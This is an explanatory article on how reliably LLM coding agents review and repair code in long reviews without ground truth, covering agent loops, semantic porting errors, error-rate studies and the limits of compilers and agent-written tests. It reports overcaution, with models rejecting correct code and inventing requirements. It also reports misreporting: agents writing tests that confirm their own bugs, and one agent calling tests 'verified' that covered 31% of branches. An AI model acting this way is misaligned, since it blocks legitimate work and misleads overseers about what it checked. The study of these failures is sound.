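# How reliably LLM coding agents check their own code in long reviews without ground truth

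## The review loop, semantic errors and ground truth

A coding agent is a large language model (LLM) that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop, through a surrounding program. Developers use these agents to write and check software. In a long review, the agent goes through hundreds or thousands of functions one by one, decides whether each does what it should, and repairs those that don't. One programmer had Claude do this while porting the battle simulator Pokémon Showdown from JavaScript to Rust. The agent often wrote the functions itself and often has no answer key. The quality of the result depends on how well the model reads code, whether it reads all of it, what other evidence it can get, and whether its repairs are correct.

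### How a coding agent runs

The model only turns text into text. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model returns further tokens one at a time. The harness, the program around the model, does the rest. It supplies the model's tools, manages its context and controls when the model runs again.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model answers with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a shell command that lists a directory. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message and no tool call. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines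 the same thing more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

This stopping rule matters in a long review because the model's own message ends the turn, and nothing in the basic loop compares that message with the work. A developer who wants the agent to continue must prompt it again or build a harness that does so. In a separate post on harness design, Anthropic mentions developers who use hooks or scripts to do this, and reports that the harness substantially affects how well long coding runs go.

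Every model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account in one call, input and output together. Each file the agent opens and each verdict it writes makes the prompt longer. If reading and discussing one function takes 2,000 tokens, a thousand functions take two million, ten times the size of a 200,000-token window. When the window fills, harnesses replace earlier context with a summary, a process called compaction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarises its own history. It keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops old tool outputs, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened last. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

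In a review loop, an agent takes items such as functions one at a time, judges each and repairs those it thinks are wrong. In a typical turn, the agent picks the next function, usually from a list in a file, and opens its source with a tool call. The harness places the text in the context. The model then decides whether the code does what it should, perhaps after running the compiler or a test. If it thinks the function is wrong, it edits the file. It then ticks the function off the list and moves on. The list has to be kept in a file because earlier text drops out of the context. By function 600, the text of function 12 has probably gone, leaving only a tick or a line in a summary. The model writes the tick itself, and the tick looks the same whether or not the model read the function.

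Some harnesses start a new session for each judgement, so the reviewer sees the code but not the conversation that produced it.

### Semantic errors

A semantic error is a mistake in code that compiles and runs but does not do what its author intended. For example, the JavaScript expression `Math.floor(x / 2)` halves a whole number and rounds down. A careless port to Rust might use `x / 2`, which rounds toward zero for signed integers, so an input of -3 gives -1 instead of -2.

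For x = −3, JavaScript computes −1.5 and then applies `Math.floor`, which rounds down to −2, as MDN's *Math.floor()* explains. Rust's *Trait Div* specifies that integer division rounds towards zero, so the Rust version gives −1. Both versions give 1 for x = 3 and −2 for x = −4, and they disagree only on negative odd numbers. The port compiles, never crashes and passes every test on positive numbers. A game that used the line to turn a coordinate into a map square would put an object in the wrong square and keep running. Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix with Rust's `x.div_euclid(2)`, which rounds down here as the original does.

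Differences of this sort are common between languages. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026), a paper on LLM code translation, gives the remainder operator as an example. With negative operands, Python's result takes the sign of the divisor, while Java and C keep the sign of the dividend. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for translating Fortran into Python, describes a rounding error with larger consequences. Fortran's `ANINT` rounds halves away from zero, while the natural Python substitute, `np.round`, rounds them to the nearest even number. The two agree on 2.25 and 1.5, but for 2.5 Fortran gives 3 and Python gives 2. In Quantum ESPRESSO, a package for electronic-structure calculations, the substitution changes all three components of a dipole from −4 to 4.

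Newer models make this mistake less often, but it is still common. Dai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 translate 50 snippets containing `ANINT` or the related `NINT`, six times each. The average number of mistranslations was 46.5 for Opus 4.6 and 34.5 for Opus 5.5. The researchers chose snippets where this mistake is easy to make, so the figures don't measure the error rate on ordinary code. But they show that a strong 2026 model can repeatedly write a plausible but wrong line, which the same model may later have to review.

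### Ground truth and weaker evidence

Ground truth is an independent source that settles whether a function is right. Software testing researchers use a related term, test oracle, for the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a leap-year function that returns "false" for 1900. To judge that output, the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. Ground truth would be an oracle that is always right, and *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) notes that such an oracle is hard to obtain in practice.

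Ground truth may not even exist. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single ground truth for every program, since two engineers, or an engineer and a user, may expect different things. A port mostly avoids this problem because it has a reference implementation, an existing program whose behaviour is defined as correct, including its faults. In the division example, −2 is right because the JavaScript returns −2. If the function were newly written, nobody may have decided what it should return for −3.

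Without ground truth, the agent has only verification signals, meaning any evidence about correctness it can obtain. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies and found that just over half reach their verdicts without any specification. They propose sorting the evidence by what someone would cite to defend the verdict. They stress that this ordering is a conceptual claim about defensibility, not a measured error rate, and that a defective specification can be weaker evidence than a well-tested reference. With those caveats, the signals available to a reviewing agent are, from strongest to weakest, as follows.

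Identical output to a reference implementation is the strongest evidence that a port is correct. One mismatch on the same input proves that the port differs, and a comparison that includes −3 exposes the division error. Matching output shows only that the programs agree on the inputs tested. The Python programs of Dai and colleagues matched the Fortran originals bit for bit on every test, and the team still added machine-checked proofs for many of its translation rules. It also matters whether the reference is independent. Mughal and Bilal rank agreement among several versions written by one model below agreement with a program that other people developed.

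An independent test suite comes next, written by people other than the agent from their own understanding of the task. A failing test shows that the code conflicts with that understanding, and the code is usually at fault. A passing suite covers only the cases those people thought of, so the faulty division passes if every test uses positive numbers.

An agent's own tests show that the code does what the agent expects, but not that the expectation is right. An agent that believes Rust and JavaScript round alike may write a test that expects −1, and the test will pass. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) explains that tests that take the code's current output as the expected value detect later changes in behaviour but cannot reveal existing faults.

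A compiler checks whether code follows the rules of the language, including its type rules in a language like Rust, but not whether the code does what the programmer intended. Both `x / 2` and `x.div_euclid(2)` take an integer and return an integer, so both compile. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) filtered model-written Python solutions to programming problems. A syntax check discarded 1.3% of them on average, and a lint check, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the code, discarded 2.6%. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, running the first ten tests discarded 90% to 97%. Rust's compiler would reject more than a Python syntax check does, but it would not catch the division error.

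The agent's own reading of the code ranks last. It is always available, but it depends on what the model learned in training, and Mughal and Bilal observe that it can be wrong with no signal that it is. The ranking follows how well a verdict can be defended, and a compiler error is nearly certain, though narrow in scope. One could argue for placing the agent's reading above the compiler because it can address what the code means, which matters more. For example, a model that recalls Rust's rounding rule will catch an error that no compiler can.

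### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A reviewer makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong function and a false rejection when it reports a correct function as wrong. Recall is the share of defects that the reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are real defects.

The table applies these terms to three invented reviewers, as an illustration. Each judges 1,000 functions, of which 100 are wrong.

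| Reviewer | Wrong functions found | False acceptances | False rejections | Right functions passed | Verdicts correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 90% | 0% | undefined |
| Misses half the defects | 50 | 50 | 0 | 900 | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Errs on 5% of right and 5% of wrong functions | 95 | 5 | 45 | 855 | 95% | 95% | 68% |

Two of the reviewers give 95% correct verdicts. One leaves 50 defects in the code and the other leaves five, at the price of 45 false alarms. The percentage hides the difference because right functions outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a reviewer earns most of its score by passing code that was fine anyway. Even the reviewer that passes everything reaches 90%. In general, if p is the share of functions that are wrong, r the recall and f the share of right functions the reviewer rejects, then

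share of correct verdicts = p·r + (1 − p)(1 − f)

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

For the reviewer that misses half the defects, p = 0.1, r = 0.5 and f = 0, which gives 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95.

Precision therefore depends on how much of the code is wrong to begin with, so a benchmark can overstate it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short functions met their written requirements. On HumanEval, a set of small Python tasks, GPT-4o with the plainest prompt passed 2.4% of the wrong functions and rejected 26.2% of the right ones. Half of the functions were wrong, so about 79% of its rejections were justified. At the same rates, a codebase with 100 wrong functions in 1,000 would yield about 98 real findings and 236 false ones, a precision of 29%. An agent told to repair whatever it rejects would edit more than twice as many right functions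 as wrong ones.

The meaning of "positive" varies between studies. Jin and Chen count correct code as the positive case, so their "false negative" is correct code that the model rejected. In studies of defect-finding, a positive is usually a defect, so a false negative is a defect the reviewer missed. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" each keep the same meaning under both conventions.

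### Looking, judging and repairing

Recall and precision describe an agent's verdicts, but a long review can also go wrong before the verdict, if the agent skips a function, or after it, if a repair doesn't help. A single closing message that the review is complete doesn't distinguish between checking every function, judging each one correctly, and making repairs that help.

Coverage is the share of the assigned functions or files whose content the agent actually read. Suppose an agent reads 800 of 1,000 functions, including 80 of the 100 that are wrong. It finds 40 of those 80 and also flags 20 correct functions as wrong. It edits all 60. Of these edits, 30 fix a real defect, 10 leave a wrong function wrong, 5 break a correct function and 15 leave a correct function correct. The log lists 60 repairs, but 75 functions are still wrong. Recall is 50% on the code the agent read and 40% on all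 the code it was assigned, so anyone who reports recall has to say which of the two they mean.

Each question also needs its own measurement. The harness's record of tool calls shows which files the agent opened. Measuring recall requires knowing where at least some defects are, so an evaluator can plant defects in the code before the review starts. To judge the repairs, the evaluator must test the code before and after the edits, including the functions that were correct at the start.

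## Judging a function by reading it

A reviewer that cannot run a function has to work out from the text what the function returns for the inputs that matter and compare that with what it should return. Even a one-line function can depend on facts from elsewhere in the codebase.

### A function worked through by hand

In this invented example, an agent has ported a JavaScript function to Rust. The function computes how many hit points a healing move restores in a game.

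```javascript
function healAmount(maxHp, fraction) {
  return Math.round(maxHp * (fraction || 0.5));
}
```

```rust
fn heal_amount(max_hp: i32, fraction: Option<f64>) -> i32 {
    (max_hp as f64 * fraction.unwrap_or(0.5)).round() as i32
}
```

The port converts `max_hp`, an integer in Rust, to a floating-point number before multiplying, so the product keeps any fractional part that the integer type seems to put at risk. For 25 hit points and a fraction of one half, both versions give 12.5.

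Both versions then round 12.5 to 13, but they differ on negative halves. JavaScript's `Math.round` rounds halves upward, so −12.5 becomes −12, while Rust's `round` rounds them away from zero and gives −13. The difference has no effect if every caller passes a positive fraction, but the port is wrong if another part of the game reuses the function with a negative fraction to compute recoil damage.

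Missing values need the same care. When a JavaScript caller leaves out the fraction, its value is `undefined`, and the `||` operator replaces it with 0.5. The port represents a missing fraction as `None`, which `unwrap_or` also replaces with 0.5. However, `||` replaces every value that JavaScript treats as false, including zero, so `healAmount(100, 0)` returns 50, while `heal_amount(100, Some(0.0))` returns 0. The reader now has to search the codebase for a call that can pass zero, such as one from an effect that blocks healing.

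A reviewer that relies on `unwrap_or(0.5)` being the usual Rust translation of `|| 0.5` will accept the port, which is a false acceptance if any caller passes zero. One that relies on the difference in rounding will reject it, which is a false rejection if callers only pass positive fractions. Both verdicts start from a true fact about the two languages. The correct verdict also depends on what the port is judged against. If the reviewer has only a written description, "restore the given fraction of maximum hit points, or half if none is given", then the port handles zero correctly and the original doesn't.

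### Error rates on short functions

Jin and Chen measured such verdicts on much easier code than a port. Their more than 700 tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP (another collection of short Python tasks) and QuixBugs (small algorithms with known defects). For each task, they paired a correct solution with a buggy one. Each model received the written requirement and one of the two functions, and could not run anything.

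The simplest prompt required only a yes or no. Another required the verdict followed by a short explanation. The longest required the verdict and then, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected function. The table gives both error rates on HumanEval for the simplest and longest prompts.

| Model | Verdict only: false acceptance | Verdict only: false rejection | With explanation and fix: false acceptance | With explanation and fix: false rejection |
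|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 5.5% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 48.8% |

Every model rejected correct functions far more often than it passed buggy ones. With the plain prompt on MBPP, false rejection rates ranged from 34.7% for Gemini to 74.7% for Llama, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct functions. False acceptance was more common on QuixBugs, where Gemini passed 22.5% of the buggy functions and Mistral passed 40%.

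Some of these false rejections may come from reasonable readings of a loose requirement. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a benchmark's official solution may be only one of several valid ones, and a model that interprets the task differently from the task's author counts as wrong. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models judge one solution at a time against its written description and reported F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, so a score of 0.8 could come from a reviewer that accepts too many wrong solutions or one that rejects too many correct ones.

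### Why models reject correct code

Jin and Chen call this tendency overcorrection. To find its causes, they sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the model gave. In 48.2% the model reported a logic error, often without naming an input that would make the code fail. In 14.1% it added a requirement that was not in the task. In 13.2% it reported a boundary error, such as a loop that stops one step too early, in code that handled the boundary correctly. In 11.7% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of the rejections reported failures that do not happen, which are harder to dismiss than style complaints because someone has to check each one.

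LLM judges also reject correct work outside ordinary programming. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) tested them on optimization models, which describe a planning problem as variables and constraints. The judges rejected correct models for letting a variable take fractional values, though the reference annotations did not require whole numbers. They reported the same confidence in these verdicts as in their correct ones.

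The prompt can greatly change how often a model accepts buggy functions and rejects correct ones. When GPT-4o had to add an explanation on MBPP, its false acceptance rate fell from 3.7% to zero, but its false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 74.1%. When it also had to supply a fix, it rejected 87.9% of the correct functions. On HumanEval, however, Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct functions when it had to explain itself, and accepted more buggy ones. Small differences between prompts should be read with caution, because results for the same prompt can differ. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the longest prompt, as the baseline for a later experiment, in which Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval is 46.0% instead of 36.0%.

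Explaining a verdict probably makes it worse because of the order of the output. Both of the longer prompts ask for the verdict first, so the model can use the explanation only to justify a verdict it has already given. The longest prompt also requires further work only after a "no", which may suggest to the model that the user expects a fault. GPT-4o's self-contradictions fit this account. Its explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it had rejected a function that it then described as correct.

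*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) directly tested the effect of asking for a verdict before or after the reason. Twelve models reviewed modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, against a written specification and without simulating them. The benchmark has 114 pairs, each with a correct and a buggy module, and the models saw one module at a time. By default, they gave the verdict first.

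For three models that answered briefly, Mahmud separately varied the instructions and the order of the reason and verdict. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Telling the model to trace the logic step by step, while leaving the verdict first, tripled the length of the output and lowered accuracy by a point. Doing both raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false rejections. In 15 responses in the default format, a model gave one verdict and then argued for the opposite. Gemma 4 31B, for example, passed a circuit and then explained that the circuit computed XOR when the specification required XNOR. With the reason first, the models judged all 15 cases correctly.

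So an explanation can help if the model writes it before answering. Models that already reason at length first gained little from the change.

Jin and Chen tried a different remedy that uses the model's proposed fix as evidence. When a model rejects a function and rewrites it, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. The filter overturns the rejection if both versions pass and behave alike, since the fix was then unnecessary, or if only the original passes. If only the rewrite passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and has the model judge again, up to twice.

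Averaged over the five models, false rejection fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while false acceptance rose by at most 2.5 points. These gains depend heavily on the benchmark's tests, which are close to an answer key. A reviewer without ground truth would have only model-written tests. A check of this kind is still valuable in a review loop because each false rejection puts working code at risk.

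### Results on newer models

Mahmud's benchmark includes models from the second half of 2026, and the best of them do much better than the five in Jin and Chen's study. The table shows results for seven of the 12 models when they give their verdict before their reason.

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 96.9% |
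| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 66.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. They differed mainly in how much correct code they rejected. Models rejected correct code for reasons similar to those seen with Python. They misapplied the language's rules on bit widths, invented requirements about timing or reset style, and objected to legal constructs. Turning on extended thinking did not change Haiku's accuracy.

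If these rates held in a long review of 1,000 functions, 100 of them wrong, Claude Haiku 5.5 would find about 96 of the wrong functions and raise about 16 false alarms, a precision of 86%. Gemini 3.8 Flash would find all 100 but raise about 118 false alarms, a precision of 46%.

A real codebase would probably be harder to judge, because Mahmud removed tasks with incomplete or contradictory specifications and each verdict concerned one self-contained module. The samples are also small. Haiku's 1.8%, for example, is two modules out of 114.

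The kind of defect also matters. Most of Mahmud's buggy modules are real failures of code-writing models. He compared these with artificial bugs, made by changing a single operator, on 42 designs that had both kinds. Across the 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator looks odd, while a model's own mistake is in code it generated to look right.

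Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found far more false acceptances on a harder selection of code. They took 90 patches (sets of code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, but stronger tests and a recheck of every label identified 55 of the patches as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 then reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering.

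The reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and the setting. They rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews, about 9%. They could also run the code and write their own tests, so a reviewer limited to reading would have had less evidence.

The errors go in the opposite direction from those Jin and Chen found. One reason is that the benchmark's tests had already removed the obvious failures. The prompt also limited the grounds for rejection to unmet requirements and functional defects that matter, which discourages invented complaints. Some of the labels are disputable, because for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, whose harness uses a model to review every change, though they published their data and preregistered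 the plan for the Opus experiment.

A model's false acceptance rate therefore depends on the code it reviews. The same model could catch nearly every bug in plainly broken functions but miss half of the bugs that get past a test suite. The rate may also depend on whether the model wrote the code itself.

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements has had mixed results. With five answers from each of three models, Mahmud found that accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. All five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, so voting could rarely change the verdict. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* reports better results. With five votes, DeepSeek-V4-flash found 93.2% of the faulty optimization models, up from 91.7%, and its false rejection rate fell from 20.0% to 11.7%. The panel had only 60 correct optimization models, so the drop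 in false rejections amounts to five verdicts. Voting can remove random errors, but not errors a model repeats in every answer, such as those caused by a false rule about the language.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every bug, sometimes for unrelated reasons. Mahmud had two other models compare the reviewer's explanations for 1,309 correct rejections with the actual defects, and a person checked the explanations the models marked as false. The reviewer had named the real defect in 94% of the cases. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, flagging 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explaining the defect in only 41%.

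Jin and Chen found that when GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval function, its explanation matched the observable symptom in 98.2% of cases, but the type of bug in only 59.1%. Most of the bugs in that set produce incorrect output, so a vague statement that the function will return the wrong result is likely to match the symptom. In one example, a loop stopped at the wrong number. The model correctly predicted the faulty output but attributed it to missing logic. An agent that repairs code from such a diagnosis may rewrite the loop when it only needs to change one constant.

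### Comparing two patches without running them

The errors so far often come from claims the model never traced through the code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, a paper from Meta, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tried to prevent this by requiring evidence for each claim. In their main task, patch equivalence, an agent was given two patches for the same issue and had to decide whether each of the project's tests would have the same result under both. Running the tests settles this question, which is narrower than whether the patches behave alike on every input. No general procedure can decide the broader question. The agent could search the repository, read the tests and run short separate scripts to check how Python behaves, but it could not run the project's code.

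One of their examples comes from Django, where two patches change how the software prints a two-digit year for dates before the year 1000:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]      # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)         # patch 2
```

Patch 1 crashes for the year 476, although both lines appear to return "76" when read on their own. The file defines its own `format` function, which Python finds before the built-in one. That function expects a date but receives the number 476. With an ordinary prompt, the agent assumed that `format` was the built-in function and declared the patches equivalent.

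Ugare and Chandra's structured format, which they call semi-formal reasoning, is a template that the agent must fill in before it answers. For patch equivalence it has these steps:

1. State the definition: two patches are equivalent if the existing tests have the same outcomes under both.
2. State what each patch changes and what the relevant tests check.
3. For each test, trace the code under each patch, claim that the test will pass or fail, and give the reason. Then compare the two outcomes.
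4. Examine the edge cases that the tests actually exercise.
5. Name a test whose outcome differs, or explain why no such test exists.
6. Derive the verdict from the definition.

In the Django example, tracing the call led the agent to look up the definition of `format` and find the crash.

Ugare and Chandra tested the template with Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs of patches that they had chosen to be difficult. Accuracy rose from 78.2% with an ordinary prompt to 88.8% with the template. Most of the improvement came on equivalent patches, which the agent wrongly called different in 22.0% of cases with the ordinary prompt and 7.0% with the template. It wrongly called different patches equivalent in 15 of 70 cases (21.4%) with the ordinary prompt and 12 (17.1%) with the template. If one patch is known to be correct, this error means accepting an incorrect patch. The agent averaged 28 steps per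 pair with the template and 10 without it.

On a less selective set, agents compared 200 patches written by an AI agent with the official fixes, and half of the patches were correct. Opus 4.5 was 86.0% accurate in a single call that included only the problem and the two patches. Its accuracy was 87.0% when it could explore the repository with an ordinary prompt, and 93.0% when the template was added. Access to more code helped Opus little until the prompt also required it to trace that code. Sonnet 4.5 improved at both steps, from 80.0% to 84.5% and then to 91.5%.

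These agents had a correct patch to compare with and could read the tests that define success. A reviewer of newly written functions usually has neither, so the 93% is best read as a favourable case. The models may also have been trained on SWE-bench issues, which could raise every score but would not obviously explain the gap between prompts.

The template does not guarantee a complete trace. In the remaining errors on the 200 patches, the agent had assumed what a function did without following it, guessed an outside library's behaviour from a function's name, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it as irrelevant. In a separate test of questions about code, the agent had to say whether a check for a missing directory was necessary. It traced five functions, found a case where the directory could be empty, and concluded that the check was needed. This was wrong because code further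 along already handled that case, but the longer argument made the answer look better supported.

Jin and Chen propose a related rule for reviewing single functions, but they did not test it. Under this rule, a reviewer that rejects code should cite the exact requirement the code violates and give a concrete input on which it fails. In the healing example, a reviewer that objected to the rounding would have to produce a caller that passes a negative fraction. The rule constrains only rejections, so it does not help when a reviewer misses a bug because it never considered zero.

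### Checking the argument with a program

A filled-in template is still prose written by a model. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to check such arguments mechanically in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*. Their agent reads code to answer a question and explains its answer. A language model then translates the explanation into facts in Datalog, a logic programming language, and a Datalog engine tests whether those facts satisfy a condition the researchers wrote for that type of question.

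A toy program from the paper sets `a` to 0 and `d` to 2 and passes both to a function that should receive only zeros. The translated facts are that `a` is zero, `d` is not, and the function receives both. A rule defines the program as unsafe if a non-zero variable reaches the function. The engine applies the rule to the facts and derives that the program is unsafe. If the agent had claimed that the program was safe, the check would have shown that the agent's own facts did not support the claim.

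Sistla and colleagues first applied the method to 20 bugs in which a program uses memory before storing a value there. A debugging tool had already detected the bugs, so the agent only had to explain them. It explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed 18 of the valid explanations after one attempt at translation and 36 after five. It confirmed none of the invalid ones. At least one explanation passed for 13 of the 20 bugs. Many valid explanations failed because the model left some of their facts out of the translation.

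They then asked the agent whether pairs of programs were equivalent, again with 20 problems. The agent was wrong on eight. The checker caught six of these errors but also rejected three of the agent's 12 correct answers.

The Datalog checker caught six errors, and in each one the agent had called two different programs equivalent. In one case, the agent assumed from their names that `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` were exact opposites, and it made the same mistake when the researchers supplied both definitions. The checker treats functions with different names as different unless it is given facts to the contrary, so it rejected the agent's claim. This rule also produces false alarms, as when the checker rejected a correct claim that a `switch` statement was equivalent to a chain of `if` statements. A checker that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six errors, but it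 would have missed the three equivalent pairs that the Datalog checker confirmed.

The larger gap is between the facts and the code. A complete check would establish that the code supports the agent's facts and that those facts support its conclusion. Sistla and colleagues checked only the second part and left the first to future work. If the translation of the toy program stated that `d` was zero, the engine would not detect the error. In the healing example, a fact stating that `unwrap_or(0.5)` behaves exactly like `|| 0.5` would lead to a valid proof that the port is correct. The paper suggests that compilers and static analysis tools could supply some of the missing facts. More recent work has concentrated on when the evidence is sufficient. In *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), fixed rules, rather than the model, determine whether the evidence the agent has collected justifies a verdict.

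## What compilers, tests and crash checks fail to show

An agent can replace some of its claims from reading code with facts by running checks, which can show that a function compiles, a test passes or a program no longer crashes. But passing a check is good evidence that code is correct only if wrong code would probably have failed it, and a lot of wrong code passes the checks that an agent can most easily run.

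As an illustration, suppose that 100 of 1,000 functions are wrong and that all 900 right ones pass some check. If 90 of the wrong functions also pass, 9.1% of the passing functions are wrong, hardly fewer than the 10% at the start. If only 10 of them pass, the share falls to 1.1%. In general,

share of passing functions that are wrong = p·w / (p·w + (1 − p)·c)

where p is the share of all functions that are wrong, w the share of wrong functions that pass, and c the share of right functions that pass. A pass is weak evidence when w is almost as large as c. The value of w also depends on the kind of error.

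A check becomes less informative as the agent uses it to fix errors. Once the agent has fixed everything the compiler rejects, compiling again won't reveal any of the errors that remain.

### Compilers and static analysis

Compilers and static analysers examine code without running it. They find undefined names, missing imports and values of the wrong type, but miss errors that leave names and types consistent, such as a wrong constant, a reversed comparison, a forgotten special case or the integer-division error. Rust's compiler would reject a port of the healing function that multiplied by the fraction without allowing for a missing value, but it accepts the port that mishandles zero.

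How much a clean result from a code analyser means depends on the programming language. *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?* covers six months of data from Kiro, a coding tool made by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Analysers reported at least one error in 26.7% of the Java files that Claude Opus 4.6 generated, 15.1% of the Rust files, 4.0% of the Python files and 1.6% of the JavaScript files. For TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, the figure was 8.6%. AWS attributes JavaScript's low figure to the limited analysis available for the language, not to better code. A clean result for a JavaScript file is therefore much weaker evidence of good code than one for a Java file. The data came from Amazon's own staff, and the checks depended on which analysers each user had installed.

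### Tests that an agent writes for its own code

An agent that chooses a test's inputs and expected values can miss an error by leaving out the input that exposes it or by expecting the wrong result for that input.

The healing function shows how a wrong expectation arises. Suppose the agent believes that `|| 0.5` in JavaScript replaces only missing values. It ports the expression as `unwrap_or(0.5)` and then tests the edge case:

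```rust
#[test]
fn zero_fraction_heals_nothing() {
    assert_eq!(heal_amount(100, Some(0.0)), 0);
}
```

The test passes because it expects the port's wrong output. It uses exactly the input on which the port is wrong, for which the original returns 50. The test also makes the error harder to fix, because if a later reviewer corrects the function, the test will fail and the correction will look like the bug.

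Starting a new session may not help. If an agent that has never seen the original works out the expected value by tracing the Rust code, or runs the function and copies the 0 into the test, the faulty port passes again.

A passing test is much weaker evidence that code is correct when the agent tends to repeat its coding mistakes in its tests. Suppose 100 functions are wrong, and each has a test on an input that exposes the error. If the expected values come from an independent source and 10 of them are wrong, at least 90 tests fail. If the agent repeats its misunderstanding in 80 of the tests, at most 20 fail. The agent's overall accuracy at writing tests does not show which case applies, because it does not measure how often the test is wrong when the code is wrong.

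Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared tests that models wrote after seeing faulty code with tests they wrote independently. The tests written after seeing faulty code had a fault detection rate of 14%. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes the same kind of comparison on benchmarks of single functions, where the rate was 25% for independent tests and about 14% for tests written after seeing faulty code, a drop of almost half. Even the independent tests missed most of the faults, so misunderstandings shared by the code and its tests are only part of the problem.

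A model may misjudge assertions because it takes the expected values from buggy code. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a model became worse at recognising correct assertions when the code it was given had a bug. In one case, it rejected a correct assertion because the method was "expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the faulty implementation.

One remedy is to derive expected values from the requirement without looking at the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) gave five models written requirements for 10 real Java bugs and no source code. The models' expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. The sample is small, however. The researchers also wrote each requirement after comparing the buggy code with the fix, so it already contained the answer, which a reviewer without ground truth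 would not have. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still requires a human.

An agent porting a program can also check its work against the original program's test suite, but the suite helps only if the agent translates it correctly. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) tested three popular coding agents on translating tests between languages. The results looked strong in aggregate but were inconsistent and unreliable.

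Agent-written tests can look more thorough than they are. Pasternak and colleagues found that agents' tests far exceeded human suites in test coverage, which measures only how much of the code the tests execute. Much of the advantage came from writing more tests, and their quality fell sharply as projects grew. The zero-fraction test above passes and executes the whole function, so an evaluation based on passing and coverage would count it as good. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* makes the same criticism of how researchers usually judge test generators.

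Agent-written tests sometimes cover little of the code. *SCATE* (2026), a paper on supervising agents that write tests, describes a run in which Google's Gemini CLI wrote tests for a Java command-line parser. The agent reported that the tests were "generated and verified", but they exercised only 31% of the code's branches. According to the paper, agents tend to test simple methods and straight-line paths even when prompted to maximise coverage. A port's special cases are often in the branches these tests miss.

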